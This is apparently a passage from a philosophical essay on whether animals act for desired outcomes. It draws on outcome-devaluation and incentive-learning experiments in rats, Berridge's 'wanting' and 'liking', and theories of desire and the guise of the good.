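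The test has to omit the food because otherwise a habit could explain the result. A rat that presses out of habit might get a pellet that now disgusts it, and press less afterwards only because the unpleasant pellet weakened the habit. If no pellets arrive, the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something bad. It can only combine what it learned about pressing with what it later learned about the food. All rats gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so the evidence is the difference in pressing between the groups.

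In a more complicated version, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution. Some rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and others had to do this in the opposite order. In the last training session, the rats performed the first action about 5.5 to 6 times a minute and the second about 6.5 to 7 times. Half were injected with lithium chloride immediately after the session, to put them off the sugar, and the others six hours later, when it would not have this effect. In a test without sugar the next day, all the rates were below four a minute. The rats injected immediately after training performed the second action significantly less often than the others, but the two groups did not differ in how often they performed the first.

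When sugar was available again, the rats that disliked it soon cut back on both actions. Leaving sugar out of the test therefore mattered, because including it would have made the first action look sensitive to the sugar's value from the start.

The action further from the food declined only if the rats had tasted the sugar again after their illness, and so had apparently learned that they now disliked it. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a Pavlovian process influences the action closest to the food. That action may therefore decline because the food's signals attract the animal less, even if the animal has no belief about what the action does.

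Giving each rat two actions with different outcomes helps show whether it acts for an outcome. In a 1985 experiment that Blaisdell describes, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then devalued one of the foods. The rats performed the action that had produced that food less, but continued with the other. They must have learned which food went with which action, or at least with which object.

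A rat might avoid a lever that signals a disgusting food because the lever itself has become unattractive. Dickinson and colleagues tested this explanation in 1996 by giving rats a single pole that they could push left for one food or right for another. After one food was devalued, the rats still avoided the direction that had produced it. Since both actions used the same pole, its attractiveness could not explain the choice.

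### When an action becomes a habit

Some rats fail this test. In 1982 Christopher Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the rats with less training, but those with more training pressed as much as rats whose pellets had not been devalued. The standard explanation is that an action starts out goal-directed and becomes a habit with practice. An overtrained rat still refuses to eat the devalued pellets, but its aversion to them no longer affects how much it presses.

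Whether rats form a habit depends on how the reward is arranged as well as on the amount of training. They form habits more readily when food becomes available after varying intervals of time than when it depends on the number of presses, possibly because pressing faster hardly increases the amount of food when availability depends on time. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson found in 2010 that rats trained on two actions with different outcomes remained sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while rats trained on one action did not. Having to choose between outcomes seems to keep them relevant to what the rat does.

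People have habits too, so the same experiment should work on them, and in 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that it did. Their volunteers learned to press buttons for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five attempts to create habits through overtraining, including attempts to repeat the Tricomi result, and none succeeded. A larger study across several laboratories by Eva Pool and colleagues (2022) also found no overall effect of longer training.

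One reason may be that people in a laboratory pay attention to the task and have plenty of time to think. In a 2019 experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, people practised pressing particular keys in response to symbols, then learned new keys for some of the symbols. They pressed the new keys when they had enough time, but after long practice they often pressed the old ones if they had to respond very quickly. The experiment changed the correct response rather than the value of an outcome, but it suggests that a habit can be present without showing in behaviour, because a slower, goal-directed process overrides it.

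The failures with people are a problem for the simple claim that practice turns goal-directed actions into habits, but not much of a problem for the test itself, since a person who presses less for an unwanted snack has passed it. The rat results show that it makes little sense to ask whether rats in general act on intentions, because the same movement, by the same kind of animal and for the same food, can depend on the food's value after 100 rewards but not after 500.

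### Allen and Bekoff's objections

Allen and Bekoff objected more broadly that no experiment can test a single belief or desire in isolation, because if a rat fails to change its behaviour, we can always suppose that it had some other belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never claimed one experiment could settle the matter, and they gave an example in which their own method would mislead. If rats learn to work for a sugar solution while hungry and are then made thirsty instead, their behaviour doesn't change unless they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this, and expected thirst to change how much the rats wanted the solution, might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desire for it at all.

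Heyes and Dickinson nevertheless insist that some possible evidence must count *against* the claim that an animal has an intention. People readily see purpose even in a sunflower that turns towards the sun or a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched. If every failed test can be explained away, the claim that an animal has intentions has very little content.

Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests paid too little attention to how animals evolved and how they live. They denied that only actions that are a rational means to an end can be evidence of mental states. On their view, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings, even if some of the resulting behaviour would fail the belief and desire criteria. Heyes and Dickinson responded that we could not tell such a map from a mechanism without content unless the animal can use it to act in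 ways that make sense given what the map represents.

Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, recommends that researchers study "intentionality", in the philosophical sense of aboutness, the way chemists studied gold. Chemists started with rough signs such as colour, density and hardness rather than a precise definition, compared many samples, and revised the category when they learned about atoms. Allen thinks researchers should likewise use philosophical theories to suggest comparisons between species, without settling on one theory in advance.

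One of Allen's suggestions is to test whether an animal can treat its own perceptions as misleading. Subordinate male vervet monkeys are less aggressive towards an infant when they can see its mother watching through clear glass. In one experiment, the mother sometimes watched from behind a one-way mirror, where the male could not see her, and she was later aggressive towards males she had seen misbehave. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but says it suggests the monkeys could distinguish seeming to be unwatched from being unwatched.

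Heyes and Dickinson disagree with Allen and Bekoff partly because they are asking different questions. Heyes and Dickinson want to know whether a particular action is a means to an outcome that the animal wants, and their criteria for this are hard to improve on. Allen and Bekoff want to know whether the animal represents anything at all. A bee that follows a dance to a patch of flowers passes Ward's test for representing a destination, but this doesn't show that it believes flying there will get it nectar. So an action that fails the criteria probably isn't a means to an end for that animal, but the animal may still represent something.

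The criteria are also harder to apply outside the laboratory. To devalue an outcome for a wild animal, a researcher would have to know which outcome the animal might be after. Chappell suggests testing competing explanations against each other. A monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a leopard may want to warn others, or it may call automatically. If it stayed silent when the only animal in danger was a rival, that would be evidence against an automatic call and a clue to what the call was for.

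### Fish and insects

Macaques, like rats, respond to devaluation. After eating their fill of one food, they choose objects that hide a different food. Results from animals other than mammals are harder to compare, partly because researchers often measure something other than an action the animal has learned as a means to an outcome.

Makoto Mizunami and colleagues reported a devaluation effect in crickets in 2019. They taught thirsty crickets that a certain odour signalled water. After ordinary training, crickets that had since drunk their fill were no longer drawn to the odour. After longer training they were still drawn to it, as though the response had become automatic. This resembles the change from goal-directed action to habit in rats, but the crickets' response was Pavlovian, like the pigeon's pecking, because they had learned that the odour goes with water, not that something they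 did produced water. The experiment therefore shows that the value of water affected their response, but not that they approached the odour as a means of getting water.

Goldfish gave a different result in an older kind of test. In 1967 Lowes and Bitterman trained goldfish with a large reward and then switched them to a small one. The goldfish kept responding as fast as before, whereas rats typically slow down after such a switch, as if disappointed, and often become slower than rats that only ever had the small reward. This is weaker evidence than a devaluation test, because the fish may have noticed the change without slowing down.

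It is therefore too early to conclude that mammals act for outcomes and that fish and insects do not. The best evidence comes from rats because researchers have spent decades ruling out other explanations for their behaviour, using the second food, the two actions and the pole that moves both ways. If a cricket learned to push a lever one way for water and the other way for sugar, and then avoided pushing it towards whichever it had just had enough of, that would be similar evidence that the cricket acts for an outcome.

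### What a devaluation effect shows

A rat that stops pressing a lever for a food it has learned to dislike must have stored something about which food the pressing produced, and must have used what it later learned about that food. This rules out a habit of the kind Thorndike had in mind, in which the outcome no longer affects the behaviour once learning is over. The pressing depends on a representation of its outcome, so by the definitions used so far it isn't a routine.

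It is less certain whether the rat *believes* that pressing causes food. Dickinson himself helped develop a model that explains the result using only associations, which are links that let one representation activate another. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes a version by de Wit and Dickinson (2009) that includes links in both directions between actions and outcomes. In this model, the sight of the lever weakly activates the rat's representation of pressing, which activates its representation of food. If the food is currently valuable, this excites a reward system, which strengthens the tendency to press until the rat presses. If the food has become disgusting, the reward system does not strengthen the tendency. With long training, the link from the lever to pressing becomes strong enough to produce the press by itself, so the model also explains habits.

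Links from outcomes to actions can also prompt behaviour. The thought of food can activate an action that has gone with food in the past, just as the smell of coffee may get someone out of bed.

An association, unlike a belief, has no content of its own. A link between pressing and food makes the rat think of one when it thinks of the other, as salt makes us think of pepper, but it does not represent that pressing *causes* food. The link is neither true nor false, and the rat cannot reason from it. Still, the associative model predicts the same drop in pressing as an explanation that appeals to a belief and a desire.

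More elaborate behaviour, such as apparent planning, is not proof of reasoning either. *What can associative learning do for planning?* reports simulations of experiments in which apes and ravens seemed to plan for the future. A model that learned the values of stimuli and behaviours from experience reproduced key patterns in the results, though this does not show that the animals learned the same way.

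To test whether rats represent causes, researchers need a case in which an association and a causal belief lead to different behaviour. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and three colleagues tried to construct one. Their rats learned that a light was followed by a tone and, separately, that the same light was followed by food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if inferring that the light had come on. They looked for food less when they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever. A causal reasoner should do the same, because a tone it caused itself is no evidence of a light. Three years later, Dominic Dwyer and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that rats busy pressing a lever have less opportunity to look for food.

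## What is it to represent an outcome as desirable?

Valuing an outcome must involve more than representing it, because the thought of the same outcome can repel a person at one time and leave them indifferent at another. A seasick passenger may picture a fried breakfast in more detail than a hungry person would, and the picture makes the nausea worse. A week later, after a large lunch, the same thought might leave the passenger indifferent.

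A representation can guide behaviour towards an outcome without representing that outcome as desirable. A car's navigation system stores a destination and finds another route when a road closes, which comes close to passing Ward's test. But it will direct a driver to a landfill as readily as to a beach, and nothing in it rates one above the other. The rat that stopped pressing a lever for a food it had learned to dislike could presumably still represent the food and how to get it. Only its attitude to the food had changed, and the navigation system has no such attitude to its destinations.

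Philosophers disagree about what it is to represent an outcome as desirable, and even about whether this attitude concerns one outcome at a time. Most theories start from the desire for a single outcome, but Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, suggests that some patterns in people's choices are easier to explain if the basic attitude ranks outcomes against each other.

### A disposition to act

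The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the action-based theory of desire as the most widely held. Its simplest version says that an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to act so as to bring that outcome about. This is too broad, because a person disposed to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Michael Smith's version requires a disposition to do whatever the organism *believes* is likely to bring the outcome about. Someone who craves a mango is disposed to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, though on a cold night they may do none of these.

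On this theory, a hungry rat desires food if the link it has learned between pressing a lever and getting food amounts to a belief. An overtrained rat may press simply because it sees the lever, in which case its pressing does not express a desire for food. A creature with no feelings could have as many desires as a person, provided it had beliefs and was disposed to act on them.

Dennis Stampe objected that even Smith's version counts some states as desires when they aren't. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, without wanting to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by saying that a desire has the biological function of producing its outcome, a function the player's belief lacks.

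A more basic complaint is that the theory leaves out value. If someone wired the navigation unit to the steering wheel, would the unit desire to reach the landfill? A defender could answer that for an outcome to be desirable to an agent is just for it to have a strong enough pull on what the agent does. But we want to explain why the rat stopped pressing by saying that the food had lost its value, and that explanation is nearly empty if the food's value is just the rat's readiness to work for it. Carolyn Morillo similarly argued that desires must be distinct from actions because they explain actions non-trivially.

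### A role in learning

Timothy Schroeder locates desire in the brain's reward system, whose best-known signal is the chemical dopamine. Haas explains in *Reinforcement learning* that dopamine neurons respond when things turn out better or worse than expected. The brain can use this signal to adjust its tendencies, so that whatever led to a better result than expected becomes more likely next time. On Schroeder's theory, which he developed further with Nomy Arpaly, to desire an outcome for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, meaning that representing the outcome drives this kind of learning.

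Suppose a football fan wanted her team to win and hears that it has. The news activates her reward system, which strengthens whatever she had been doing, perhaps including wearing a particular scarf. She will usually also feel pleased and go to more matches, but Schroeder thinks these are effects of the desire. He and Arpaly compare the theory to the discovery that water is H2O. People don't learn the word "desire" by hearing about dopamine, just as they don't learn "water" from hearing about hydrogen.

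On this theory, an animal can desire an outcome without acting for its sake. Thorndike's cats may have clawed at the latch from habit, without any thought of the fish outside, but they still desired the fish if a representation of eating it strengthened the clawing. A desire can thus produce a habit that persists after the desire has gone. Similarly, a rat desires food if its representation of food drives learning, whether or not it knows that pressing a lever brings food.

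The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the stranger consequence that a creature unable by its nature to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder can accept this because he is describing what desire turned out to be, not what people have in mind when they use the word.

The theory also covers only things desired for their own sake. Haas gives the example of coffee. Drinking it may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but grinding acquires *expected value* because it leads to the drink. She proposes that to desire something is to attribute reward or expected value to it, through processes the person may be unaware of. In the models she describes, acting from habit means choosing an action because of the value it has built up from past results. Under her proposal, an overtrained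 rat would seem to desire to press the lever even if it no longer desired the pellets.

### A feeling that experience corrects

The philosopher Peter Railton starts his account of desire with feeling. His *That Obscure Object, Desire* (2012) responds to critics of the idea that a bare disposition could give anyone a reason to act. One of them, Warren Quinn, imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes near, but not in order to hear anything. According to the reading notes *Railton, Peter* (2013), Railton agrees that the man has no desire, because he lacks a favourable attitude, which in an ordinary desire combines attraction to an outcome with striving for it.

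In a 2017 essay, which *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018) quotes, Railton breaks a desire into three connected parts:

1. The agent has some degree of positive feeling towards a representation of an outcome.
2. This feeling produces an expectation that the outcome will be satisfying or beneficial, along with a matching degree of motivation to bring it about.
3. The feeling then grows or fades depending on whether the outcome meets the expectation.

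Railton gives the example of a woman who wants to be a lawyer at a top firm, becomes one and enjoys it less than she expected. As the disappointment continues, her desire weakens. The action-based theory could describe the change in her motivation, but Railton's account also explains it.

A rat could easily have a desire of this kind, since it needs only to like a food, expect to like it again and work for it because of that expectation. A habit seems to be a desire that has lost this last link, because the behaviour continues however the outcome turns out. A creature without feelings would have no desires on this account, however well it pursued its goals.

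*On Desire 2018. Part 53* accepts that desires change in this way but doubts that the change amounts to learning an outcome's true value. Someone who vomits after eating a poisonous mushroom may afterwards pick every mushroom out of their food. The experience has changed what they want, but most mushrooms on a dinner plate are as good as before. The devaluation experiments relied on the same kind of error, because the food was harmless.

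*Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009) raises a different problem. A person who wants to try an exotic fruit because they expect a new and pleasant taste seems to want the fruit only as a means to the taste. If every desire includes an expectation of satisfaction, perhaps every desire is really for satisfaction. I think Railton could answer that expecting satisfaction can regulate a desire without making satisfaction its object. A father who wants his daughter to do well may expect to be glad when she does, and may care less over the years if he isn't, but his desire was still for her success.

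### Pleasure as part of the representation

In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book *Explaining our Actions*, Peter Carruthers defines a desire as a representation of an action or outcome "with pleasure built into it". When someone considers having dinner by the sea, valuation networks in the brain respond to the imagined scene with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and this response becomes part of how the person represents the dinner. Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience, or of an imagined outcome, its *valence*.

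Philosophers have more often explained pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience that one wants to have or to continue. Carruthers thinks this is backwards. People take pleasure in finishing an onerous task, but they rarely want the finishing to go on or wish for another such task.

The most unusual part of Carruthers's view is that a desire can be correct or incorrect. Philosophers usually contrast beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, with desires, which are supposed to make the world fit them. Carruthers thinks only *intentions* are supposed to make the world fit them, apart from a raw urge to move that comes with a desire and has to be held back. On his view, the pleasure in a desire carries information about how useful something is for survival and reproduction, and it is mistaken if the thing isn't useful. The rats that learned to dislike harmless sugar were therefore wrong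 about it, much as a person can misjudge a distance. Anyone who enjoys a sweetener with no calories is presumably wrong in the same way.

An animal can represent an outcome as desirable without having a concept of usefulness. To the animal, valence is just a quality that varies in degree and affects its choices. On a rival theory, valence is a command, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!", and a command cannot be true or false. Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that valence is better understood as representing value.

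This view distinguishes a goal from its value unusually clearly, by treating the value as an input to a decision and the goal as its output. A person might picture two restaurants, find one more appealing and form the intention to go there. The other restaurant still appeals to them, but its appeal no longer guides anything. The navigation unit has only the goal, because the driver did the valuing.

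A rat has a desire if its representation of food includes some degree of pleasure. A habit requires no such representation of the outcome, though the action itself may become attractive. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes someone who has fetched candy from a shelf so often that they find themselves walking there without thinking of candy. Whether a creature without feeling can have desires depends on what feeling means. Carruthers holds that pleasure can be unconscious, so a creature that is never conscious of anything might still have desires.

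### Rats that had to taste it first

These accounts do not explain how an outcome gets its value. Experiments on rats show that it is at best half right to say that bodily need supplies this value, making water desirable when an animal is thirsty and no longer desirable after it drinks.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, describe an experiment by Dickinson and Dawson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for a sugar solution and the other for dry food pellets. The rats were then made thirsty and tested without either reward. They favoured the action that had produced the solution only if they had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty, even though the solution is much more useful to a thirsty rat.

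Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only how thirsty the rats were. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink in cages without levers, half of them while thirsty and half after they had had plenty of water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the drink while thirsty. Before the test, half of them got as much water as they wanted.

| Tasted the drink beforehand while | State during the test | Presses in the test, as a share of the last training session |
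|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty, but had never tried the drink when not thirsty, pressed as much as before. Their score of 107% was not reliably higher than the thirsty rats' scores. Only the rats that had tried the drink when not thirsty pressed reliably less than the others. In a further experiment, 36 rats learned a separate action for each of two drinks, having tasted one while thirsty and the other while not. When tested without thirst, they cut back on the action that had produced the drink they had tasted without thirst. A general loss of interest in the test cage would have affected both actions equally.

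The rats that kept pressing knew what the lever did and no longer needed water. But they had not learned how little the drink was worth to them when they weren't thirsty, so they kept using the value they had given it while thirsty. Rats must therefore store the value of an outcome separately from the need that first made it valuable.

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, conclude that needs such as hunger do not directly determine the value of a goal. An animal has to eat a food while in a given state, and it learns the food's value in that state from its own reaction. They call this process *incentive learning* and say it frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". It also means that an animal can work hard for something it has no use for.

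*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* retells a similar story about Dickinson on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to the stalls to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already acquired the aversion when he set out, but it did not yet affect his plans.

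Balleine and colleagues think a similar delay explains why rats that had been ill after drinking sugar often had to taste it again before they worked less for it. Illness first creates a hidden aversion, and the rat values the sugar less when it notices its own disgust. If the sugar had simply become a signal of illness, a single bout of sickness should have been enough to make the rats work less.

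Robert Rescorla found exceptions in the 1990s. He made rats ill once after they had consumed one of two foods, and they immediately worked less for that food without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues answer that Rescorla's rats could reach the food without pushing open a flap, which made pressing the lever the last step before eating. In their own apparatus, changes in hunger immediately affect how rats push the flap and, without the flap, how they press the lever. This answer is plausible because, when rats performed two actions in sequence, both illness and a full stomach immediately reduced only the action closest to the food.

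Other exceptions depend on what the rats already know. Rats favour a very dilute sugar solution as soon as they are thirsty, possibly because it tastes like water, which they have drunk when thirsty all their lives. A shift from thirst to hunger also changes what rats work for without any special experience. Incentive learning is therefore not always required, but one clear case where it is required is enough to show that an animal's need for an outcome can change without changing the value it places on that outcome.

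In the flap experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry, and were then tested when full, pressed it often but seldom opened the flap to look for food. Their pressing suggests that they desired the food, but their failure to look for it suggests that they didn't. Dickinson and Balleine explain this by proposing that two processes motivate the rat. One works through cues that have accompanied food, and hunger affects it directly. The other uses the value that the rat has learned to place on the food. This is a problem for a theory that identifies desire with a disposition to act, since the rat has a different disposition for each process.

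### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides reward differently, into "liking" and "wanting". "Liking" is the brain's pleasure reaction to a reward when it arrives. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and behaviour. He uses quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. Researchers can measure "liking" from facial reactions, since rats, monkeys and newborn babies all lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter.

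In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. Such rats stop eating and drinking, and will starve unless they are tube-fed. They had apparently stopped wanting food but still liked it. They reacted normally to the taste of sugar and bitter quinine, they could still learn to dislike a taste that had been paired with illness, and a drug that makes food more palatable to ordinary rats had its usual effect on them.

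This is evidence against Morillo, who identified pleasure with the release of dopamine. Schroeder, who treats pleasure as one effect of the reward system, can accommodate it more easily. Neither Railton nor Carruthers can say that pleasure is sufficient for action, though both might say that these rats still found sugar attractive but could not turn the attraction into effort. The evidence is limited because lip-licking shows that the brain has reacted to a taste, not that the rat enjoyed it.

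Addiction suggests that the opposite separation also occurs, since the compulsion to take a drug can persist even as the drug gives less and less pleasure, or eventually none. Railton (2017), in *Desire and Addiction*, describes this as "a regulative failure internal to desire". Disappointment should weaken the desire, but it doesn't, because addictive drugs act directly on the wanting system. On the action-based theory, by contrast, the desire is very strong but not defective.

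Berridge and Mike Robinson made rats want something they had only ever found disgusting. The rats had never lacked salt. Periodically, a small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats soon avoided the stick, and one pressed itself against the opposite wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce a severe salt craving and brought out the stick again, without the spray. Almost at once, the rats ran to the stick, jumped on it and gnawed it.

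Nothing in the rats' experience had taught them that salty water could be good, so their wanting did not come from a remembered pleasure. This seems to contradict the incentive learning experiments, in which rats had to try a drink in a new bodily state before that state changed how hard they worked for it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes that timing explains the difference. On this account, the stick came just before the salt, so it triggered an expectation of the taste that inborn circuits could evaluate according to the body's current needs. A rat at a lever still has to walk to the food and open a flap, and by then the expectation may be too faint for those circuits to evaluate. The essay also raises the possibility that the rats might have been slightly short of salt at some point and eaten faintly salty food, in which case they had learned something relevant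 after all.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports the idea that inborn circuits responded to the cue. Some rats had to press a lever to get salt water but got plain water without pressing. For the others, the two drinks were swapped. When the experimenters induced a need for salt, rats pressed more if they had tasted more salt water in that cage, but those that had pressed for salt water pressed no more than those that had pressed for plain water. The craving made the rats more active in a place they associated with salt, without directing them to the action that had produced the salt water.

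An animal can feel a strong pull towards a cue without valuing an outcome and choosing the means to it. Liking also differs from representing an outcome as desirable, because it is a reaction to something the animal already has. The value that rats acquire through incentive learning is a better candidate. It attaches to a particular outcome, it can be out of date, and it affects whichever action the rat has learned will produce that outcome. Rats seem to acquire this value through liking, which fits Railton's account best. The salt experiment is harder for him, because those rats had learned nothing favourable about salt. He would have to say either that their wanting wasn't a desire or that a new bodily state can change how an animal feels about an outcome before it has any relevant experience.

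### Does desirability have to be felt?

Galen Strawson thinks that representing an outcome as desirable requires feeling. He asks us to imagine creatures that cannot act, and have no disposition to, but feel pleased at some things and displeased at others. They seem to have desires, and apparently only their feelings could make this true. Strawson also holds that a state cannot be about anything without consciousness. If so, an unconscious creature could not represent an outcome at all, let alone represent it as desirable.

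Incentive learning is a more empirical argument for the same side. The rat's planning evidently has no direct access to what its body needs, or it would have adjusted to thirst immediately. The rat finds out by drinking and registering its own reaction, and the natural description is that the drink *feels* better to a thirsty rat. On this view, a function of experience is to let the part of the mind that chooses goals detect needs it otherwise could not.

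The best reason against this view is that a signal could play this role without being felt. Carruthers points out that the gut sends reward signals about sugar and fat to regions below the cortex, and that these work as unconscious pleasure. If such a signal can raise the value of a food, valuing the food does not require consciousness. Schroeder's theory also implies this, since reward-based learning does not require awareness.

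I think the second side has the better argument about how desirability works. We can describe every step in the incentive learning experiments, from tasting the drink to storing its value and using that value later, without mentioning a feeling. Strawson's creatures make it plausible that feeling is *sufficient* for caring about an outcome, but there could still be other ways to represent its value. It is harder to say whether an outcome could be good from the point of view of a creature that felt nothing, and experiments on rats are unlikely to settle that. Suppose an experimenter put sugar solution straight into a thirsty rat's stomach, so that the rat couldn't taste it, and the rat later worked harder for the solution when thirsty. This would show that taste is unnecessary, but the rat might still have felt its thirst fade.

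## Must an agent see something good in what it intends?

The *guise of the good* is the old thesis that whoever acts intentionally sees some good in the act or in its result. On this view, intentional agents differ from a navigation unit, which can direct a driver to a landfill without regarding the landfill as worth reaching. If the thesis is true, a creature that could not represent anything as good could not intend anything, however cleverly it pursued its goals.

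Tenenbaum, in *The Guise of the Good*, traces versions of the thesis back to Plato, and Kant called it an "old formula of the schools". The thesis demands less than it may seem to, because "good" stands for anything favourable, including the pleasant, the beautiful and the lesser evil, as Orsi explains in his survey of the same name. The agent can also be wrong about the good it sees. Someone with tired eyes who reaches for eye drops sees some good in using them, even if they have picked up the wrong bottle and the liquid stings.

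Defenders of the thesis also hold that seeing some good in an outcome is part of what makes a state a desire or an intention. Hobbes, by contrast, held that people call things good because they desire them, so on his view seeing something as good explains nothing about desire.

### A saucer of mud

The best-known modern argument comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. Suppose someone says they want a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says they just want it. We would not understand the wish. It would make sense if they said that the smell of mud reminded them of a river they loved as a child.

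Tenenbaum gives the example of a person pumping water who explains that the water will then go a mile further south. We would naturally ask why they want that. If they say that children there would otherwise have no clean water, nobody needs to ask again. Anscombe called an answer like the second one a *desirability characterisation*, and thought that the question "What do you want that for?" arises until someone gives one. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, says such answers make any further question idle or impossible.

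Anscombe restricted what could count as such an answer. Bond, in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as requiring that the good the agent has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good". Wanting mud because it is Tuesday is unintelligible, but wanting it in the mistaken belief that it will cure a rash is intelligible, because relief from a rash really is a good thing.

This is an argument about what people can make sense of, and more is needed to reach a conclusion about what an intention is. A person who cannot say what is desirable about mud might still go out with a saucer and fetch some. Raz, in *On The Guise of the Good*, sets out three premises that would close the gap:

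1. People act intentionally when they act for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons.
2. Stating the intention behind an action identifies central features of those reasons.
3. A fact is a reason for an action because it shows that the action has some value.

It is supposed to follow from these premises that people who act intentionally do so because they believe there is some good in what they are doing. Raz defends only a modified version of this. The first premise is hard to apply to a rat, which would have to see something as a reason. Critics have challenged both the first and third premises.

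### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn describes a man who turns on every radio he comes near, but not in order to hear anything. The man isn't acting by mere reflex. *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, by Smithies and Weiss, specifies that he will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. His movements vary while his target remains a radio that is on, so he comes close to passing Ward's test for representing an outcome, and he has an intention in the broad sense. He lacks only a sense that it would be good for the radio to be on.

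Quinn's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. On a common theory, to desire something for its own sake is to be in a state that disposes one to bring it about.
2. The man is in such a state about radios, and there is nothing more to the state than that.
3. The state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, even when doing so would cost him nothing. It may help to explain causally why he does it, but it does not make doing it sensible.
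4. Disposing someone to act is therefore not enough to give that person a reason.
5. To have a reason, the man would need the thought that turning on the radio leads to something good or away from something bad.

The fourth step follows from the second and third. The third is an intuition that Quinn doesn't argue for, so Smithies and Weiss supply an argument. If the man stopped to ask himself why he was doing this, he would find that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and isn't benefiting anyone. He could discover his disposition only by watching what he does, and discovering that one tends to do something doesn't count in favour of doing it. Smithies and Weiss rely on the principle that someone has a reason to act only if it would be rational for that person, on reflection, to believe so. They mean reasons relative to the person's own information, so a man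 who wants gin and has good grounds to think his glass contains it has a reason to drink it, even if it is actually petrol.

The argument is weakest at its fifth step, because the man might lack something other than a thought about goodness. Michael Smith suggests that he lacks any tendency to *like* the radios being on. Smithies and Weiss say that he lacks a feeling of attraction to turning them on. Attraction differs from liking, since people look forward to a retirement that will bore them and enjoy parties they dreaded. Smithies and Weiss also argue that having a reason to act doesn't require a belief about value. A hungry animal has a reason to look for food, although it may be unable to form such beliefs. In Mark Twain's story, Huck Finn's sympathy for Jim gives him a good reason to help Jim escape from slavery, although he believes that morality requires him to turn Jim in. Nor would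 a belief about value be enough. If the man acquired a completely irrational belief that turning the radios on was valuable, he would have no better reason to do it than before. If this is right, Quinn's example supports theories on which desire involves feeling more than it supports Anscombe's view.

Quinn wrote that he was "not at all sure of the answer" to the question of whether the example shows that the man has no *desire* to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss are sure that he has no such desire. They think it is part of our ordinary idea of desire that a basic desire, one that rests on no further reason, gives a person some reason to act, and that the man has no such reason. A defender of the action-based theory can reply that some basic desires, including this one, give no reason to act.

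Whether goals require desirability hardly depends on who is right here. Whatever we call the man's state, it combines with his beliefs about where the radios are and sends him to them. Smithies and Weiss accept that a creature with no feelings could have states that motivated it exactly as ours motivate us. Quinn's example therefore doesn't support the idea that a goal can't move someone to act unless its outcome is represented as desirable, since the example only works if such a goal can.

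### Wanting what one takes to be bad

The most direct way to attack the thesis is to find people who want what they think is bad. Gary Watson described a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, and an exhausted mother who in a desperate moment wants to drown her screaming baby in the bath.

Hawkins (2008) argues in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* that no account on which desires are beliefs about value can describe this mother correctly. If her desire is a belief that drowning the baby would be good, she contradicts herself, because she also believes it would be terrible. Saying that she believes only that the quiet would be good misdescribes what she wants, because she was tempted and horrified by the thought of drowning the baby itself.

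In a 1979 paper, Michael Stocker complained that philosophers assumed that "the good and only the good attracts". He thought both halves of this claim were false. People are sometimes drawn to what is bad, and a person worn down by illness or despair may see as much good in helping others as ever but no longer feel drawn to it. The second case is compatible with the basic thesis, because it shows only that seeing good is not *sufficient* for desire. But it is a problem for Graham Oddie and Tenenbaum, who identify desiring something with its appearing good.

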